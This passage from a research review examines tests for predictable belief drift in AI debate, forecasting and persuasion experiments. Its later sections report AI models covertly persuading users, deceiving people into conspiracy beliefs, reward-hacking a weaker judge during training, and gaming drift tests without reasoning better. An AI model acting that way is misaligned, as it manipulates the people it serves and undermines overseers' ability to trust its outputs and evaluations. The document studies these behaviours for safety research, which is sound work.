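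The researchers conclude that the judge favored the last speaker, but the result may instead come from how the models got their sides. Before each debate, one model chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own. It often chose the side this judge would like and left its opponent the side it preferred itself. The real judge didn't have those opinions, and it was fairly set in its views, choosing the same side of a question in 85.9% of repeated debates. If the model that chose its side usually spoke first, it may often have lost because it picked a side the real judge disliked.

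The 2026 experiment is a cleaner test because it showed judges the same arguments in both orders. With no implanted view, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Both models therefore chose whichever side came first about 70% of the time, whereas a judge that ignored order would have done so half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

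This preference for the first speaker also explains much of the apparent harm debate did to small models. For Gemma judges with a true implanted view, the figure rose from 77.0% to 94.8% when the true argument came first, but fell to 29.3% when it came second. Debate looks only mildly harmful in the average of the two, 62%, where the very large bias toward the first speaker is not visible.

### Debaters arguing against their own view

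The 2025 experiment also tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe. The researchers asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its view, and dropped a question if rewording it changed any model's answer. They then had the models argue both sides and rated their persuasiveness with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view.

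If models argue less well for what they don't believe, that would support debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the evidence that they argue less well is weak. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's view, and rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation for why debaters won more often when defending their own view is that the judge shared many of their opinions, which would help them win even if their arguments were no better.

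The judge gave no opinion before the debates, so these results show who won but not whether anyone's belief moved.

### Both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning rather than judges' beliefs. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy questions. After writing each of its three speeches, a debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The researchers then repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself.

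| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should always average 50%. The opening estimates were already too high in the first two versions, and in all three the estimates then rose significantly. Prasad and Nguyen say that hearing opposition should have lowered the debaters' confidence, but a single debater may rightly become more confident after a weak reply. The average over both sides, however, can't rise if the debaters update correctly from accurate expectations, because any increase in one side's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

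By the end, both debaters put their own chances of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates between different models. The researchers call this logically impossible. The two estimates can't both be correct, but two debaters can hold them, especially when each has just written a speech that the other hasn't yet seen. That difference in information doesn't explain the rise in confidence, though, because the debaters made every estimate at the same point in a round.

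A model's bet may not be a pure estimate of its chance of winning, because the prompt described the number as a bet and asked the model to think of it in dollars. Someone who is 60% sure of winning might bet $90 or $10, depending on their attitude to risk. A model that raises its bet during the debate could be imitating gamblers rather than reporting a higher chance of winning. A debater may also expect to win without having become more convinced that its side is right, and the researchers never asked about that.

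### Copies that count each other's answers

Some systems use a cooperative form of debate that has no judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, answer again, and vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions this discussion leaves each model's expected belief in the correct answer unchanged.

In their model, each agent keeps a score for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total score. The agent answers at random according to these beliefs. It then adds one point to an answer for each agent that gave it, counting itself. If p is an agent's belief in the correct answer, the theorem is

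E[pₜ | all scores at t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

Suppose five copies each start with 3 points for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each believes the correct answer at 60%. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. If three do, each copy adds a point for every answer and its scores become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In any one round, the belief can end between 30%, if nobody answers correctly, and 80%, if everyone does. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the agents' average belief, which is true at the start for identical copies that all hear each other.

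This result is stronger than conservation of expected evidence, because even someone who knows the right answer would expect no change. The copies' answers contain no new information, and a rational agent that knew this would ignore them. These agents update anyway, so they can become more confident without becoming more accurate. If all five copies agree on an answer, each one's confidence rises from 60% to 80%, but on questions like this the answer is still right only 60% of the time. A test of average updates can't detect this unless it also checks whether the answers were right.

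The theorem assumes that agents only count answers, so an agent that presents a flawless proof adds one point, the same as an agent that guesses. The theorem shows that counting the votes of one's copies adds nothing, but it doesn't rule out that a good argument could help.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea with groups of five small models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of the group's final answer when every model could read all the others' answers.

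| Model | One agent | Vote, no discussion | Two rounds, then vote | Five rounds, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting helps because agents make different mistakes. Discussion can remove that benefit by making them agree, which would lower the group's accuracy even if each agent's own accuracy stayed the same.

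The researchers report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds and take this as support for the theorem. Flat average accuracy is weak evidence for the martingale property, because opposite movements can cancel. When Claude judged debates with an implanted view, its overall accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 50.8%, while the two groups' choices moved apart. Individual agents' accuracy may not always have been flat either. On arithmetic problems, one Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but the group's answer was right only 67% of the time after three rounds. Individual accuracy could have stayed near 81% only if all five agents were right whenever the group was right, and two of them were right whenever it was wrong.

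Discussion did help when the researchers stopped agents from changing a correct answer. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%, but the method can only be used on questions whose answers are already known. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 75%, slightly below voting without discussion.

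### Which records allow a drift test

A proper drift test needs a probability from the same judge before and after the debate, and nothing else about the question can change in between. The table shows how closely each dataset meets these conditions.

| Data | What they allow |
|---|---|
| Prasad and Nguyen | A direct test of the average update, but only for beliefs about winning |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | A test on the side advocated, using choices, or using probabilities once someone converts each judge's confidence |
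| Carro and colleagues, people | Tests on the prior, the side and the order, after the same conversion; wrong priors could explain any drift |
| Carro and colleagues, models | A good test of order effects; the prompt undermines tests on the prior |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | No drift test, because the judge gave no belief before the debate |
| Choi and colleagues | No drift test from average accuracy alone |

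Carro and colleagues have published the data from their 2026 experiment, so other researchers could calculate each judge's update instead of relying on group averages. To remove the two largest problems, researchers could repeat the model experiments with the same instructions before and after the debate, and ask directly for the probability that a statement is true.

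## What predictable drift shows about bias and manipulation

A failed test shows that someone could have predicted how a reasoner's beliefs would move, but it doesn't show why they moved that way. Even after a researcher rules out rational exceptions such as forgetting, several explanations remain, and some of them produce the same test results.

### Causes that look alike

The table shows the sign each cause tends to produce in each test. The signs apply when priors average 50%, the researcher assigned sides and speaking order at random, and the outcome isn't part of the series. The revision and movement tests use the judge's belief after every speech. The other tests compare its belief before the first speech with its belief after the last.

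| Cause | Slope on the prior | Latest revision regressed on the last | Excess movement | Side advocated | Speaking order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | + | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Underreaction | + | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| Overreaction | − | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Reading noise | − | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Favoring a lone advocate's side | 0 | + | − | + | One speaker only |
| Favoring the last speaker | 0 | − | + | 0 | + |

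Entrenchment and underreaction produce the same signs in every test. A researcher can tell them apart by withholding new evidence. A belief that keeps moving anyway is probably entrenching, unless it is still adjusting to earlier evidence. Outcomes also help distinguish the two, because underreaction leaves final beliefs too close to 50%, so more than 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, while entrenchment leaves them too extreme, so fewer than 70% do.

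Overreaction and reading noise also look the same, but reading each belief twice can separate them. The two readings will differ if they are noisy and agree if the model overreacted. A wrong prior can produce the same pattern as any of these causes. Overly extreme priors give a negative slope as later evidence corrects them, and overly cautious priors give a positive one.

A judge's bias toward an advocate can look like a general tendency to underreact or overreact to evidence. Suppose a judge favors one advocate and goes from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80% over three of that advocate's speeches. The revisions all go in the same direction, and excess movement is −0.06, which would suggest underreaction. A judge who favors the last speaker might go from 50% to 65% after one side's speech and then to 45% after the other's. Excess movement is then +0.06, which would suggest overreaction. A researcher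 studying debates should therefore run the tests on side and speaking order before interpreting the other tests.

Some causes can also cancel each other. If priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and reading errors have one of 5, the errors will make a true slope of 0.0625 appear as exactly zero, hiding the fact that the model is becoming more entrenched at every step.

### False alarms

A researcher can make a perfect forecaster fail the test by choosing the wrong questions. In the earlier example of events with a 1% daily chance, forecasts on questions still open after two weeks have fallen by 11 points. The other 13% have already resolved yes, and a researcher who leaves them out omits the 74-point rises that balance those falls.

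Testing only questions that resolved no has a similar effect and also distorts the slope. Suppose a forecaster starts half of its questions at 20% and half at 80%, both calibrated, and then updates correctly on a signal that is right 80% of the time. Among the questions that resolve no, forecasts that started at 20% fall by 5.3 points on average, and those that started at 80% fall by 21.2. The slope on the prior is −0.26, which looks like strong overreaction. The slope is also −0.26 among questions that resolve yes, but it is zero across both groups together. The safest method is to list every question that was open on a chosen date and follow all of them, including those that close early.

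A belief reader can also mistake cautious wording at the start of a text for entrenchment. If the number a model gives before writing matches its final one, the model probably changed its wording, not its belief.

A third kind of false alarm comes from treating several updates on the same question as independent. If ten judges read the same debate, an unusually good speech will move most of them the same way. Suppose 100 debates have ten judges each, and the updates of any two judges of the same debate have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,000 updates then contain only as much information as 270 independent ones. A test that ignores the correlation will raise a false alarm about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

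The usual remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole debates or questions instead of single readings. Akke and colleagues resampled their datasets first, then the models, prompts and repeated runs within them. They collected about 40,000 reasoning traces, but note that the effective sample size for comparing how well models chose experiments is set by the number of datasets, which was seven.

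### Faults that a passed test can hide

A belief that never changes passes every test in the table, and opposite biases can also pass by cancelling out. If half of a panel's judges lean ten points toward the first speaker and the other half lean ten points toward the last, the panel shows no overall order effect. Testing each judge separately would reveal the bias if each had judged enough debates.

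The order in which a researcher asks questions can hide a bias too. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether language models resist evidence that conflicts with what they have already concluded. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Gemma-4-MoE seemed to be free of this bias, but only because of the order of the questions.

An advocate can steer even an unbiased judge by choosing which evidence to gather. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, this choice changes a rational judge's verdicts without changing the judge's average belief.

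### How many questions a test needs

A small study can also pass a biased reasoner simply because it has too little data. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent updates needed to detect an average drift is

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of updates / drift)²

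The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power target. If updates have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average drift of 3 points takes about 350 questions.

For the slope on the prior, the formula is

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of updates / (slope × standard deviation of priors))²

If the priors also have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a slope of 0.05 takes about 3,100 questions because the effect is so small. A belief that starts 20 points above the average moves only one point further than an average belief does.

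Smaller updates make the slope easier to detect. If they vary by only 5 points, as they might from one reasoning step to the next, about 200 updates are enough. Tests of single reasoning steps can therefore detect slopes that a study of whole debates would miss.

Extra judges help less than extra debates. With the earlier correlation of 0.3, detecting a 3-point drift requires about 130 debates with ten judges each, or 1,300 judgments, compared with 350 debates with one judge each. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 92 people judged debates. If their updates varied by 20 points and were independent, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a drift only if the drift was about 6 points or more.

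### Why drift does not prove manipulation

Whether an AI advocate manipulates judges depends on how it changes their minds. A study that finds judges' beliefs drift toward whatever the advocate argues is therefore not enough to show manipulation, even if the study is large and careful.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers relevant facts and sound reasons that people can examine for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction but emphasizes awareness more, describing manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

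Under either definition, drift and manipulation can occur separately. An honest expert who corrects a common misconception will move people in a predictable direction, because their priors were wrong. A liar may cause no average drift in a judge who expects lies and discounts them correctly, even though some of the lies still succeed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation." In one of its experiments, six leading models caused such shifts between 82% and 99% of the time, but an honest model with good arguments could do so just as often.

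Large shifts can come from information alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and the evidence suggested that this was because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The information may not have been accurate, so this doesn't rule out manipulation, but it offers another explanation for the AI systems' advantage.

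Counting manipulative tactics doesn't settle the matter either. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, mostly using conversations with Gemini 3 Pro. They told the model to pursue a hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and gave it the goal but told it not to deceive in another. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior. The researchers therefore measure the use of tactics separately from these changes, which they call "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may change people's minds as well as manipulative ones.

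### A hidden persuader with a small effect

Open persuasion can cause more drift than hidden persuasion, so drift does not measure manipulation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found this in an experiment with 3,160 American voters, who used a chatbot built for the study for four weeks and were then randomly divided into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

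The hidden campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale that combined three questions, the hidden campaign produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant, and the open conversation produced a shift of 0.36.

The two chatbots differed in more than secrecy. The hidden one mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. When it brought up the subject, the sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that secrecy makes an argument weaker, but it does show that ranking the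 two chatbots by how far they moved people would put the deceptive one far below the open one.

The hidden campaign would also be hard to detect with the tests in the table. The chatbot pushed supporters down and opponents up, so their changes would partly cancel in a plain average. Regressing those changes on the prior would give a negative slope, the same sign as overreaction. Velez and colleagues could measure the effect because they knew which way the chatbot was arguing with each person. Comparing only the final opinions of two groups would require about 13,600 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

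Reading a chatbot's replies is a more promising way to catch covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion has to appear in those replies, so outside auditors could send the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes. Users also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it.

### Comparing honest and deceptive advocates

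An experiment can get closer to identifying manipulation if the researcher controls whether the advocate is honest:

1. Choose questions with known answers that the judges are unlikely to know, and set some aside.
2. For each session, randomly decide whether the advocate argues for the right or the wrong answer, and whether it must be honest or may deceive. Use the same questions for both kinds of advocate.
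3. Tell the judge which answer the advocate will defend, but not whether it is honest. Ask for a probability before the first argument and again after the last, with the same instructions both times.
4. Compare how far honest and deceptive advocates move the judges.
5. Repeat the comparison on the questions set aside, without changing the analysis.

The last step matters because a researcher who looks for 20 unrelated patterns in one dataset has a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck.

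Suppose the experiment gives these average movements toward the advocate's answer, in percentage points:

| Advocate | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | +15 | −9 |
| May deceive | +15 | +9 |

Deception moves judges 18 points further toward a wrong answer. The average of all four numbers is +7.5, so the judges also trust advocates too much. These findings are separate, because if every number were 7.5 points lower, the judges would pass the test on the side advocated, but deception would still move them 18 points further. To detect a 3-point difference between honest and deceptive advocates of wrong answers, a researcher would need about 700 sessions with each kind of advocate, assuming that updates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

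*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment. In it, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the models were free to lie, they shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. When the models could provide only accurate information, they became much worse at promoting the theories. This comparison is good evidence that false or misleading claims accounted for much of the persuasion, which the size of the shift alone could not have shown.

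People were poor judges of whether a model had misled them. Those who spoke with a model promoting a conspiracy theory rated it more informative and collaborative than others rated the model arguing against one. Asking people whether the advocate seemed fair therefore can't replace the honest comparison group.

This design measures only the effect of deception, so a researcher would need further groups to study other forms of manipulation, such as flattery, pressure or a misleading choice of true facts. It also shows how vulnerable judges are to a model instructed to deceive, but a researcher would have to check a deployed model's claims to find out whether it deceives people without such instructions.

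### Judges exploited during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. As training went on, the Gemini model learned to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems, so the judge approved more of its answers while fewer of them were correct.

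Debate reduced this effect. When a second copy of the model criticized each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers for actually being correct. But Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic, and they think that without these restrictions, debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge. They contrast their result with a study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but exploitation of the judge got worse.

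Neither result is a drift test, but a drift test could serve as an alarm during training. Suppose a judge gives each answer a 70% chance of being correct before reading it, and 70% of answers were correct when training began. If the judge's estimates after reading average 85% later in training, a developer can see the 15-point drift without knowing which answers are correct. The model being trained may have improved, or it may have learned to exploit the judge. Checking 100 answers would usually be enough to tell whether 85% of the model's answers are correct or only 65%.

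The alarm would stop working if the developer used the judge's recent approval rate as its new prior. The prior would then be 85%, the judge would go on to approve 85% of the answers, and it would pass the test however many of them were wrong.

### Training a model to pass the test

Developers could also train a model to have no drift, as He and colleagues suggest. But a model can remove drift without reasoning any better, either by never changing its stated beliefs or by stating its eventual answer at the start. An entrenched model could also add random noise to its stated beliefs until the slope reached zero.

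If a model keeps moving from 60% to 75%, training could remove the drift by lowering the final forecast or by raising the first one, and the test doesn't show which change is right. If 60% of the events happen, raising the first forecast to 75% worsens its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2625.

Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning method, the most direct attempt so far, reduced drift, but its effect on calibration varied even within one test. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error was 0.125 when it answered once. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.194 with one seed answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five. Kim and colleagues warn that the method doesn't remove deep-seated biases.

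Another approach is to train a model to ignore a misleading cue instead of penalizing drift. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to multiple-choice questions. X was the right answer half the time, so following the claim was no better than guessing. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalized it for following the claim to a wrong one, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the crowd.

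The training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 70.1% to 83.3% when the claim was misleading. It also partly reduced biases it didn't target. On the validation questions, the original model was right 92% of the time when the correct option came first and 41% when it came second. After training, it was right 88% and 63% of the time, so it still favored the first option, but about half as strongly.

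The method has a drawback if the cue is informative outside training. Majority opinion is often real evidence, and a model that has learned to ignore it will underreact to it.

A developer who trains against drift should therefore also reward accuracy on questions with known outcomes, using a strictly proper score such as the Brier score. Keeping some drift tests out of training would also help. If the model improves only on the tests it trained on, it has probably learned to pass them without becoming a better reasoner.
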